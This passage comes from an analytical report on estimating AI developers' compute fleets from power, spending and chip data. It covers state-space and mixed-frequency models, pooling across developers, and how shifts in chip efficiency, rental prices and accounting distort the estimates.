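The price and efficiency variances go into the filter's starting matrix $P$, and the variances for power and spending become measurement noise.

With so few anchors, the priors strongly affect the result. Suppose an anchor measures the fleet with an error of 0.17 and the year-end spending rate has an error of 0.15. Together they measure the price with an error of 0.23. Combining this measurement with the price prior in the table gives the prior 68% of the weight and lowers the standard deviation only from 0.155 to 0.128. Because the final price still depends mostly on the prior, it's worth rerunning the model with other reasonable priors and publishing the differences.

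Vague priors don't solve the problem. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues refitted their simulated data with Bayesian software, the estimates no longer clustered at zero and looked reasonable, but they were often still biased.

Some uncertainties also don't fit a single bell curve, such as whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT or facility power. The estimator can run the filter once for each reading, weight the results by Epoch AI's probabilities, and then shift the weights toward the reading that better predicts later figures.

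### Pooling developers

The growth rate needs a prior too. Economists often have a good idea of an economy's long-run growth, and Ankargren and colleagues found that building such beliefs into their model generally improved its forecasts. For a developer's compute, the nearest substitute for such beliefs is the growth rate of other developers' compute.

A hierarchical model assumes that each developer's log growth $g_i$ comes from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If $s_i$ is the error in developer $i$'s own estimate, the pooled estimate is

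$$w_i\,g_i + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}.$$

The model relies more on the group when a developer's own estimate is less precise. The next table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates for the ends of 2024 and 2025, with an assumed $\tau$ of 0.2. The errors are calculated from the published intervals as if the two year-end estimates were independent, which probably makes the errors too large.

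| Developer | Fleet growth in 2025 | Error $s_i$ | Growth after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7-fold | 0.31 | 4.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 4.5-fold | 0.24 | 4.2-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4.0-fold | 0.51 | 4.0-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold | 0.48 | 3.9-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1-fold | 0.13 | 3.4-fold |

The five growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.22 on the log scale. Errors in these estimates would produce a standard deviation of about 0.36 even if every developer had grown at the same rate, so the estimates are no evidence that growth differed between developers. Five developers are also too few to rule out a difference, so the person making the estimate has to choose $\tau$.

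Modelers can also pool noise levels. Auger-Méthé and colleagues ran into the estimation problem while tracking 15 polar bears on drifting sea ice. For three bears, the fitted error in the ice data was almost zero and the estimated movement was relatively high. Nothing suggested that the ice data for these bears were more accurate, so the researchers proposed a single error term for all the bears. A compute model could likewise use one error term for all satellite-based power estimates, regardless of which developer uses the site.

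Epoch AI already does some pooling by hand. It assumes that the Nvidia part of Anthropic's fleet has the same chip mix as OpenAI's. If the assumed mix is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction, and a joint model should account for this correlation.

Pooling pulls each developer's estimates toward the average, so it works badly for developers that really are unusual. It also assumes that one developer's growth doesn't shrink another's fleet. That assumption failed when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, because the chips moved from one fleet to the other.

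### Limits from chip supply

Developers can't use more chips than exist, but the worldwide total is too high to constrain the estimates much. The five labs' central estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, while about 16 million were probably running worldwide.

Limits on particular chips are more useful. For example, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would use about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's ranges allow Anthropic up to 1.9 gigawatts in total and a Trainium share of up to 70%, or 1.33 gigawatts of Trainium, which is more than Amazon's entire stock would use. The model samples the two numbers independently, so it can produce this combination. By a rough calculation, only about 2% of samples would exceed the limit, so enforcing it would slightly lower the top of Anthropic's interval.

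### Other ways to mix annual and monthly data

Economists have several alternatives to a hand-built state-space model. In the equations below, $z$ is a monthly proxy.

**Temporal disaggregation** means splitting annual totals into months, as the Chow–Lin method does. That method dates from 1971, and *Disaggregating Time-Series with Many Indicators* gives its equations as

$$x_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho\,u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

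European statistical offices use this method to compile national accounts. With a single proxy, the method has four unknowns, and even a small test problem in *tempdisagg* has 40 annual values. *Sparse Temporal Disaggregation* (2021) warns that the usual estimate of the error variance is too low. With three annual totals and two coefficients, ordinary regression theory implies that this estimate averages a third of the true value.

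Denton's method, also from 1971, estimates no parameters. In its proportional form, it chooses the monthly path that minimizes

$$\sum_t \left(\frac{x_t}{z_t} - \frac{x_{t-1}}{z_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

while matching the totals. In other words, it keeps the conversion factor as smooth as it can. That makes it a reasonable way to fill in the months between two OpenAI anchors. But it treats the anchors as exact and gives no interval, and after the last anchor it can only hold the conversion factor constant.

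**Bridge equations** average the proxy over the year and regress the annual figure on it:

$$Y_T = a + b\,\bar{z}_T + u_T$$

Three annual figures leave one degree of freedom, so a 90% interval has to extend 6.3 standard errors each way, compared with 1.65 in a large sample. The state-space model works in logs and fixes $b$ at 1, which reduces the 6.3 standard errors to 2.9.

**MIDAS regression** (short for mixed data sampling), which Ghysels and co-authors developed, lets recent months count for more or less than earlier ones. In the version that Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2010), in *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions*, describe, two parameters control all the weights:

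$$Y_{T+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \sum_j w_j\,z_{T-j/12} + u_T, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of years ahead. The restriction matters because the number of free weights grows quickly. In an example from Babii and colleagues, 35 monthly series over four quarters require 420 coefficients, but there are fewer than 300 quarters of postwar GDP data. They used machine learning to set most coefficients to zero, and their nowcasts matched or beat the New York Fed's. For one developer, even the restricted equation has five unknowns, including the error variance.

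**Mixed-frequency vector autoregressions** (MF-VARs) let every series depend on the past of every other:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{b}_0 + B_1\mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \dots + B_p\mathbf{y}_{t-p} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ includes the unobserved monthly values of the annual series. With one lag, a system of compute and three proxies has 30 parameters. A 22-variable system has at least 759, and Chan and colleagues needed strong priors to estimate one of that size for the US economy.

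| Method | Unknowns, one proxy | Result | With three annual figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow–Lin | 4 | Monthly path | Too few data |
| Denton | 0 | Monthly path, no interval | Usable between anchors |
| Bridge equation | 3, or 2 with $b = 1$ | Annual figure | Very wide interval |
| MIDAS | 5 | Annual figure | Too few data |
| MF-VAR, one lag | 9 | Monthly path and forecast | Depends on priors |
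| Year-end Monte Carlo | 0 | Level on one date | Usable at each anchor |

The state-space model of compute is in effect an MF-VAR in which engineering knowledge replaces most of the coefficients.

### Which method wins in economics

MIDAS and the Kalman filter often predict GDP about equally well. Bai and colleagues showed mathematically that the two methods give almost identical predictions when the filter's model is right. In simulations where the economy had two hidden factors but the filter's model had only one, MIDAS usually had the smaller prediction error, by 10% to 20% on average.

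For US GDP from 1979 to 2009, using each method's best single indicator, MIDAS had a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations of GDP growth one quarter ahead, compared with 0.69 for the filter. Four quarters ahead, the filter's error was 0.67 and MIDAS's was 0.74. The published version, Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2013), concludes that the filter is a bit more accurate in most cases but takes much more computation. *MIDAS vs. mixed-frequency VAR* (Schumacher, Marcellino and Kuzin, 2009) found a similar pattern for the euro area with 20 monthly indicators. MIDAS tended to do better at short horizons and MF-VARs at longer ones.

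Simple models can also forecast better than complex ones. In *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting*, McAlinn (2018) compared nowcasts of US GDP from 1991 to 2015. Before any monthly data for the quarter were available, a model that used only past GDP beat nearly all the MIDAS regressions and every MF-VAR. With two months of data, most of the mixed-frequency models beat the GDP-only model. McAlinn's own method, which makes a separate forecast from each series and learns how to combine them, was at least 10% more accurate than every other method, and 14% to 70% more accurate with two months of data. The MF-VARs were too unstable to fit on ten-year windows, which contain 40 quarterly GDP figures.

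The largest gains came from a method that needs far more data than any developer publishes. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) applied machine learning to about 70 variables over 134 quarters in Singapore and typically cut errors by 40% to 60% relative to standard benchmarks, including a state-space factor model.

The horizon results slightly favor a state-space model for compute, because the latest anchor can be almost a year old. But all these comparisons used decades of data for fitting. With only a few annual reports, the number of parameters a method has to estimate is a better guide to choosing it than its ranking in those comparisons.

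### Monte Carlo or state space?

Epoch AI's Monte Carlo estimates use no time-series model at all. Each draw for a year-end is simply a product:

$$\text{H100e}^{(s)} = P^{(s)} \times k^{(s)}, \qquad s = 1, \dots, S$$

Here $P$ is power, $k$ is H100e per megawatt and $s$ indexes the draws. Readers can look up the range for any input and, if they disagree with it, change it and rerun the model. A question with two possible answers, such as whether a figure refers to IT or facility power, needs no special treatment. The method doesn't model how compute changes between dates, since three annual figures could hardly support such a model.

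A state-space nowcast requires an assumed standard deviation for monthly growth, and this assumption largely determines the nowcast's interval. The earlier projection of OpenAI's fleet to November 2026 used 0.03 and gave 2.6 to 8.6 million H100e before accounting for the 2026 budget. Halving the standard deviation gives 3.2 to 6.9 million, and doubling it gives 1.5 to 14.4 million. OpenAI's three power figures aren't enough to determine which value is right.

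The main argument against separate year-end estimates is that they throw away information about continuity. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Someone who treats the two published year-end intervals as independent would put the 90% range for that growth at 3.0- to 6.7-fold. But if OpenAI meant facility power in one year, it almost certainly meant it in the other, and that error cancels out of the growth rate. So do errors in server overhead and in how OpenAI counts its power. Keeping these the same in both years narrows the range to roughly 3.8- to 5.4-fold. (The simulation may already reuse these draws, since the documentation describes only the rounding error as independent from year to year, but the published intervals don't reveal it.)

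A year-end estimate also doesn't change when a new spending figure comes out the following October. Anyone who needs a number for today has to extrapolate, which requires the same assumption about growth, usually unstated.

The two approaches are easy to combine. An estimator can draw the conversion factors and growth assumptions from stated ranges, run the Kalman filter once for each draw, and give more weight to draws that predicted the published figures well. This keeps every assumption visible and still lets new data change the estimate. The small benefit from merging OpenAI's power and spending estimates suggests that combining the approaches adds little for a year-end with its own anchor. The combination is worth the extra work for the months since the last anchor, as long as the estimator also shows how the interval changes with the assumed variability of growth.

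## Why a proxy's relation to compute shifts, and by how much

An estimator who reuses last year's conversion factor assumes that the chips, prices and contracts behind it haven't changed. Write $k$ for H100e per megawatt and $p$ for dollars per H100e-hour, with a subscript 0 for last year's value and 1 for the current one. Keeping the old value multiplies the estimate by

$$\frac{k_0}{k_1} \text{ for power}, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ for spending}.$$

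If chips become more efficient, an estimate based on power is too low, and if they become more expensive to rent, an estimate based on spending is too high. Some of these changes build up by a few percent a month as a developer adds newer chips to its fleet. Others take a few weeks, such as when one developer hands a building full of chips to another.

### Newer chips do more per megawatt

Hopper chips such as the H100 give 688 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and Blackwell GB200s give 1,210. A fleet's average therefore rises as Blackwell chips make up more of it. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet by the company's published power figures shows how fast its average rose.

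| Year-end | Published power | Estimated H100e | H100e per megawatt | H100e using the previous year's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 515 | |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 386,000 | 643 | 309,000 |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 | 917 | 1,222,000 |

Keeping the old factor would have made the estimate 20% too low in 2024 and 30% too low in 2025, when the factor rose by 43%, or about 3% a month. (The 917 is slightly above the 890 given earlier because Epoch's model adjusts the 1,900 megawatts up to 1,950.)

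These ratios are estimates based on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI's chips mirror Nvidia's sales. Nobody outside OpenAI has counted its Blackwells. Epoch AI calculates that uncertainty about how long chips take to reach OpenAI could by itself change the 2025 ratio by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16.

The drift in H100e per megawatt will probably slow until Nvidia's next chip generation, Vera Rubin, arrives and presumably speeds it up again. A GB300, the updated Blackwell chip, has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, but its server draws 6% more power. By Epoch's method, that gives about 1,140 H100e per megawatt. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, which gives about 1,210. If OpenAI tripled its power again in 2026 and used all the new power for Blackwell chips, its average would rise by a fifth, to about 1,100.

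A developer's average H100e per megawatt can also fall when the developer takes on older hardware. The Colossus 1 data center, which Anthropic took over in 2026, has about 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells. By Epoch's power figures, that comes to about 780 H100e per megawatt, below the 865 that Epoch estimates for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Eight-bit and four-bit arithmetic

The formula $6ND$ gives the same number of operations whether a developer trains in 16, 8 or 4 bits, but the number format affects how many of those operations a chip can do in an hour.

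An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 396 trillion operations a second. Its 8-bit peak is twice as high. A developer that switches to 8 bits will probably reach a smaller share of the new peak, because some steps usually stay in 16 bits and the chips still have to wait for one another. At 30% of the 8-bit peak, the chip performs 594 trillion operations a second, 1.5 times as many as before. An estimator who didn't know about the switch would underestimate the run's FLOP by a third.

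Four-bit arithmetic widens the gap between chip generations. A GB200 can run it at up to twice its 8-bit speed, while Hopper chips have no hardware for it. A GB200 therefore equals about five H100s for 4-bit work, compared with 2.5 for 8-bit work. A fleet that divides its power equally between Hoppers and GB200s has 949 H100e per megawatt by the usual 8-bit definition and about 1,550 by peak 4-bit speed. Actual training would gain less, because developers are unlikely to do every step in 4 bits.

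The legal thresholds count operations without weighting them by precision. A developer that moves to lower precision can reach 10^26 FLOP with less chip time, so two models with the same FLOP count may have needed very different amounts of hardware. Frontier developers rarely disclose which format they use, and outsiders can't infer it from power capacity or a cloud bill.

### Prices fell for two years, then rose

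According to Epoch AI, a one-year H100 contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. By October 2025 the price had fallen to $1.70. An estimator who still used the 2023 price that month would have undercounted the chips by 43%.

The price of Hopper chips rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, although most of the industry had expected it to keep falling as Blackwells arrived. An estimator who kept using the October price would have overestimated the number of chips by 38%. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand from coding agents and from image and video generation. Supply also suffered as memory prices headed for four to five times their level a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

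List prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October 2026, Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time rose 15%, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and the cloud company Runpod's H100 price rose 21%, from $3.29 to $3.99. Large developers pay far less than list price under long contracts, so the percentage increases are more useful than the prices themselves.

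How much prices change also depends on the chip. In Sarı's index of posted prices, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. In the spot market, the same amount of computing can be priced differently on different chip generations. Tunguz reports that the B200's premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026. Because a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, the H200 went from twice as expensive as the B200 per H100e-hour to about 1.4 times as expensive.

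Market prices take time to affect a large developer's costs. AI labs mostly sign contracts of four or five years, and Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. March 2026 prices will therefore show up mostly in 2027 bills. If two-thirds of a developer's fleet is new this year and it bought all the new capacity at a price 38% higher, its average price would rise by 25%. If it bought only a tenth of the new capacity at that price, the average would rise by 2.5%.

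A shortage can change the average much faster, as it did for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The price for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers was $1.25 billion a month, according to the company's prospectus, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimates that Anthropic also rented about 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, or 240,000 H100e if they were Blackwells. On those figures, the price was $3.30 per H100e-hour.

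Short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill that quarter. If Anthropic paid $3.30 for short-term capacity and $1.70 for the rest, its average price was $2.24. Using $1.70 for the whole bill would overestimate the fleet by about a third. The $1.70 is an assumption. If Anthropic's long-term price was lower, the overestimate is larger.

### Chips that arrived but couldn't run

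When GB200 racks reportedly overheated in early 2025, many chips that Nvidia had already recorded as sold didn't start running for months. Epoch AI concludes that the ratio of running to sold compute was unusually low in the first half of 2025, but gives no figure for it.

For a rough calculation, suppose cumulative sales triple every year and chips normally start running one quarter after their sale. Chips started in the latest quarter should then provide 24% of the running fleet's computing power. If half of that 24% was in GB200s that couldn't run, the running fleet was 12% smaller than expected, and an estimate from sales was 14% too high. If the problem delayed all of that quarter's chips, the estimate was 32% too high.

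Estimates based on power may have been too high as well. If Blackwells arrived late, OpenAI would have used more of its power for Hoppers, which do less computation per megawatt. A developer's cloud bill should have been a more reliable proxy, at least where the developer started paying only when the chips became available.

Epoch AI doesn't know of comparable trouble with the GB300. It also argues that an industry-wide delay can't last long without reducing sales, since customers eventually stop buying chips they can't install. Nvidia's strong later sales are therefore evidence that the GB200 problem was temporary, but they came too late to inform monthly estimates in the spring of 2025.

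### Colossus changes users

In May 2026 a large data center passed from one frontier developer to another within weeks. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company urgently needed chips. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, "within the month".

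Colossus 1's power use and chip count didn't have to change when Anthropic began using the site. But Colossus 1 was equivalent to 24% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and an estimator who tracked only the sites Anthropic was already using would have missed those chips.

The announcement also left out part of the deal. It mentioned only Colossus 1, and Axios reported that SpaceX's own lab would continue on Colossus 2. Two weeks later, the prospectus Willison quotes showed that Anthropic had access to capacity at both sites. Anthropic paid a reduced fee while capacity ramped up in May and June, so even the payments were a poor guide to the number of chips in those two months.

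SpaceX now reports its total computing capacity but doesn't break it down by user. The total was 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. If that figure is IT power and all the chips outside Colossus 1 are Blackwells, it would support computing equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s.

Rental income gives a rough idea of how many of those chips SpaceXAI could use. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) puts SpaceX's third-quarter revenue at $14.58 billion. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of it, or $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, that would rent an average of about 700,000 H100e. (Anthropic bought $5 billion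 of short-term capacity in the same quarter, so most of it may have come from SpaceX.)

Google's contract for another 280,000 H100e took full effect in October. That would leave SpaceXAI with about 900,000 H100e, roughly half the total, so counting every chip as SpaceXAI's would overstate its compute by about a factor of two. The result depends heavily on the assumed price. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, SpaceXAI would have about 1.1 million H100e.

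Another large change may be happening now. Anthropic's full payments of about $3.1 billion a month could start in December 2026, according to Business Today. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 1.3 million H100e, more than Anthropic's entire fleet a year earlier. But the contract has a 90-day notice clause, so the chips could go back to SpaceXAI almost as quickly in 2027.

### Which computing belongs to whom

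Accounting choices can change how much compute a developer appears to use, even if the chips it uses stay the same. Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales of Claude as its own and pays for the computing, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider on Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft pays for the computing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that American accounting rules permit both approaches.

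Epoch AI estimates that the choice changes OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by around 10% to 25%. The upper end is for OpenAI, because Microsoft's machines could add as much as a quarter to its fleet. The lower end is for Anthropic and is based on its payments to partners, which reportedly totaled $360 million in 2025. The partners reportedly received about half the gross margin, or 20% to 40% of the revenue from these sales, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch uses a figure of roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Since less than half of Anthropic's compute went to running models, partner sales accounted for about 10% of its compute.

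That share may have grown since then. OpenAI calculated that its own accounting method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. From this, Epoch infers that OpenAI believed somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners. OpenAI is a competitor, so this is weak evidence.

What counts as OpenAI's compute changed in April 2026, when OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud company. Those payments were for OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI had been receiving 20% of that revenue.

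Ending those payments lowers OpenAI's revenue even if customers use its models just as much, so estimates of inference compute based on revenue have to adjust for the change. It also strengthens the case for leaving Microsoft's machines out of OpenAI's total, since OpenAI no longer earns a share of the revenue from them. The freedom to sell elsewhere could also shift customers from Microsoft to chips that OpenAI pays for. If all of them moved, OpenAI's fleet would grow by up to a quarter, but the total compute used to run its models would stay the same.

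Anthropic's accounts may soon change too. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide land, power and data-center operations, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a UA.News summary of a Fortune article, dates the first leases and purchase commitments to around September 30, 2026.

A cloud company's price covers all its costs, from chips to electricity, plus profit. Under the new plan, Anthropic may record some of these costs separately and avoid some of the profit margin. Interest alone makes up about 14% of the total cost of a five-year lease with equal payments and an illustrative 6% interest rate, and over a fifth of the first year's expense. If Anthropic reports interest outside its compute expense, an estimator who keeps using a cloud price will underestimate the number of chips.

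### The causes in order of size

The table ranks the causes by the largest error each could produce in the examples above. A factor of 2 means the estimate is twice or half the true value. Changes in the share of compute used for training can be larger than any of these, but they affect a later step.

| Cause | Size of error | Effect on power estimates | Effect on spending estimates | Speed | What outsiders can see |
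|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus changing users | About 2 for SpaceXAI, 1.2 for Anthropic | Too high for SpaceXAI, too low for Anthropic | Small for Anthropic, whose bill includes the rent | Weeks | The deals, but not the current split |
| Rental prices | 1.9 for OpenAI in 2025, 1.3 for Anthropic in 2026 | None | Too low in 2025, too high in 2026 | Usually gradual, sudden in a shortage | Market prices, but few contract prices |
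| From 16-bit to 8-bit training | About 1.5 | FLOP too low | FLOP too low | From one run to the next | Very little |
| Newer chips | 1.4 for OpenAI in 2025 | Too low | Small, if prices are up to date | Gradual | Nvidia's sales, but not each developer's chips |
| GB200 delays | 1.1 to 1.3 for estimates from sales | Probably too high | Small for cloud bills | Sudden, lasting months | News reports, but no count of idle chips |
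| Cloud-partner accounting | 1.1 to 1.25 | Too low if partners' chips count | Too low if partners' chips count | Sudden, with a new contract | Part of the terms |

The factor of 1.9 for prices comes from OpenAI's implied price, which fell from $3.02 to $1.61 per H100e-hour during 2025. Errors in the fleet estimates may explain some of that fall, so the 1.9 is probably less certain than the 1.4 for newer chips.

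Causes that shift the power and spending estimates in the same direction are the hardest to notice, because the two estimates can agree while both are wrong. A change of number format does this, since it alters the FLOP per H100e-hour however the estimator counted the chips. So does leaving out Microsoft's machines, if neither OpenAI's power figures nor its cloud bill includes them.

Separate causes can also happen to shift two proxies' relation to compute in the same direction, as newer chips and lower prices did in 2025. With the conversion factors from the end of 2024, an estimate for OpenAI a year later would have been 1.22 million H100e based on its power and about 930,000 based on its spending. The two estimates would have looked reasonably consistent given the usual margins of error, but both were far below 1.74 million.

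In 2026 the same two causes may work in opposite directions. Suppose a developer's fleet improves by a fifth per megawatt, as in the example for OpenAI, and its average price rises by a third, as in the example for Anthropic. If an analyst still used 2025's factors, the power estimate would be 18% too low and the spending estimate 32% too high. The spending estimate would be about 60% above the power estimate, a gap large enough to suggest at least one factor was out of date.

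## Detecting a shift and allowing for it

An outdated conversion factor keeps a proxy above or below the model's predictions month after month. Noise can look the same for a while, so anyone making the estimate needs a rule for when to suspect that the factor has changed.

### Monthly surprises

If the model is right, each innovation divided by its expected standard deviation,

$$u_t = \frac{v_t}{\sqrt{Z P_{t|t-1} Z' + H}},$$

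behaves like an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. About one month in 22 will fall outside ±2 by chance, so a single large value proves little. A running sum is better at picking up small errors that persist. For a proxy that may be running high, the usual version is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t - 0.5),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ passes 4, and a mirror-image sum for a proxy that may be running low. If every reading shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about eight months on average. Waiting for one reading beyond three standard deviations would take about 44. When nothing has changed, the two sums together give a false alarm about once in 14 years.

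In practice the test is weaker, because a Kalman filter moves its predictions toward the new readings and can absorb a shift before the sum reaches 4. Monthly surprises from a single proxy can therefore catch a sudden break but will mostly miss a gradual one. For example, OpenAI's computing power per megawatt rose by about 3% a month in 2025. A filter that uses only megawatt readings can't distinguish this from a fleet growing 3% a month more slowly, which is well within the range of growth rates a reasonable prior allows.

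### When an anchor arrives

An anchor can reveal gradual drift if it doesn't depend on the same conversion factor. OpenAI's power figures, for example, imply that its rental price fell by 0.63 on the log scale during 2025.

That sounds decisive, but both ends of the comparison are uncertain. If each fleet estimate has an error of 0.17 and each year-end spending rate an error of 0.15, the standard deviation of the measured fall is

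$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.17^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2} \approx 0.32.$$

An apparent drop of nearly half in the price is therefore only two standard deviations from no change. Some errors in the power figures probably repeat from year to year and cancel out, which would raise the difference to about 2.6 standard deviations. A 20% shift would be undetectable whether or not those errors cancel.

The anchor also doesn't show when the shift happened. If the price fell suddenly in March, a smoother designed for gradual change will spread the fall over the whole year, making the summer's estimates wrong.

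### When proxies disagree

Subtracting the logs of two proxies removes compute from the comparison:

$$y_{1,t} - y_{2,t} = (c_{1,t} - c_{2,t}) + (e_{1,t} - e_{2,t})$$

If this difference moves by more than noise can explain, at least one conversion factor has changed. The estimator can detect this without knowing the true level of compute. The test doesn't show which factor changed, and it misses any shift that affects both proxies equally.

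Identifying which indicator has become unreliable usually takes outside knowledge. In the Ecuadorian data that Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues used, bank lending normally fell in recessions, but during the 2020 lockdown it kept growing while national sales fell by nearly 40%. Banks had let customers postpone or refinance their loans, so lending was temporarily no longer a good sign of economic activity.

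### Anthropic's spending and power

Spending and power estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI currently show this kind of disagreement. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion), but its estimated year-end power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's (1.4 gigawatts against 1.9). Anthropic therefore appears to have had 1.77 times as much power per dollar of cloud spending as OpenAI. The mismatch is about two standard deviations, based on Epoch AI's error ranges for the power figures and a 20% error for each spending figure.

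Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations:

- Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year, so the annual bill understates its year-end fleet.
- Anthropic pays less for compute because much of its fleet is custom chips.
- Anthropic's chips do less computation per megawatt, so its share of compute is smaller than its share of power.
- The spending and power figures rest on different accounting methods.

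Anthropic's accounts, which came out after Epoch AI wrote its analysis, give a rough size for each. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion for 2025, and Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half. More than two-thirds of the spending therefore came in the second half. Spending in the fourth quarter was $2.9 billion, an annual rate of $11.6 billion.

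An estimator can work out Anthropic's compute spending for the first quarter of 2026 from revenue. Tom's Hardware puts second-quarter revenue at about $46 billion annualized, and Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute. That implies $5.5 billion of compute spending in the second quarter and leaves $3.4 billion of the first-half total for the first quarter, or $13.7 billion annualized. The rate on December 31 was presumably between the fourth-quarter and first-quarter rates, at around $12.6 billion. That is 51% of OpenAI's rate, which was about $24.5 billion. Late growth couldn't raise this percentage much, because a surge in the last days of December would have appeared in full in the first quarter, and Anthropic's rate for that quarter is only 56% of OpenAI's.

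The table divides the factor of 1.77 among the four explanations. The calculation is illustrative.

| Explanation | Factor | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting ($7.3 billion instead of $6.8 billion) | 1.07 | OpenAI's audited accounts; whether each power figure means IT or facility power |
| Growth late in the year | 1.15 | OpenAI's quarterly spending; opening dates of Anthropic's sites |
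| Less computation per megawatt | 1.08 | Number of chips of each type at both companies |
| Cheaper compute | 1.33 | Contract prices by type of chip |

The price factor is what remains after accounting for the other three factors. It implies that Anthropic paid $1.21 per H100e-hour, 25% less than OpenAI's $1.61. If 55% of Anthropic's computing power came from custom chips that cost 44% less, its average price would be 24% lower, so cheaper chips could explain nearly all of the difference. But any error in the 1.4-gigawatt figure would also change the price factor. If the true figure was 1.2 gigawatts, the price factor would be only 1.14.

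The error could also run in the other direction, because the 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic comes from OpenAI's memo, which Quartz (2026) describes as presenting Anthropic as compute-constrained. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's power, the true gap between the two ratios was even larger.

Satellite evidence supports the higher ratio. If Anthropic had 42% of OpenAI's power, it would have had 0.8 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier alone had over 0.6 gigawatts of IT power in late 2025. The Mississippi site, which Anthropic probably also uses, would add about 0.27 gigawatts. Together, the two sites exceed 0.8 gigawatts without counting any of Anthropic's TPUs or Nvidia chips. The annual spending ratio is therefore a poor guide to relative capacity, and a joint model should give each developer its own price.

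None of this shows that Anthropic's price was changing, which would take a second pair of figures for another date. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo forecast 3 to 4 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. Third-quarter spending annualizes to about $39 billion, so even at 4 gigawatts Anthropic would be paying around 10% more per gigawatt than a year earlier. But the forecast predates the SpaceX deal, so it may be too low.

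### Letting the factor drift

The simplest way to allow for shifts is to add the log conversion factor to the model's hidden quantities and let it follow a random walk:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim N(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

If an anchor fixes compute with a standard deviation of $s_0$, an estimate from the proxy $m$ months later has a standard deviation of

$$s_m = \sqrt{s_0^2 + m\,\sigma_c^2}.$$

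Suppose $s_0$ is 0.16 and a developer's latest spending implies 5 million H100e at the price calculated from the last anchor. The table gives 90% intervals in millions of H100e, excluding noise in the spending figure.

| Months since anchor | Constant price | $\sigma_c = 0.05$ | $\sigma_c = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8–6.5 | 3.7–6.7 | 3.4–7.4 |
| 6 | 3.8–6.5 | 3.6–7.0 | 3.1–8.1 |
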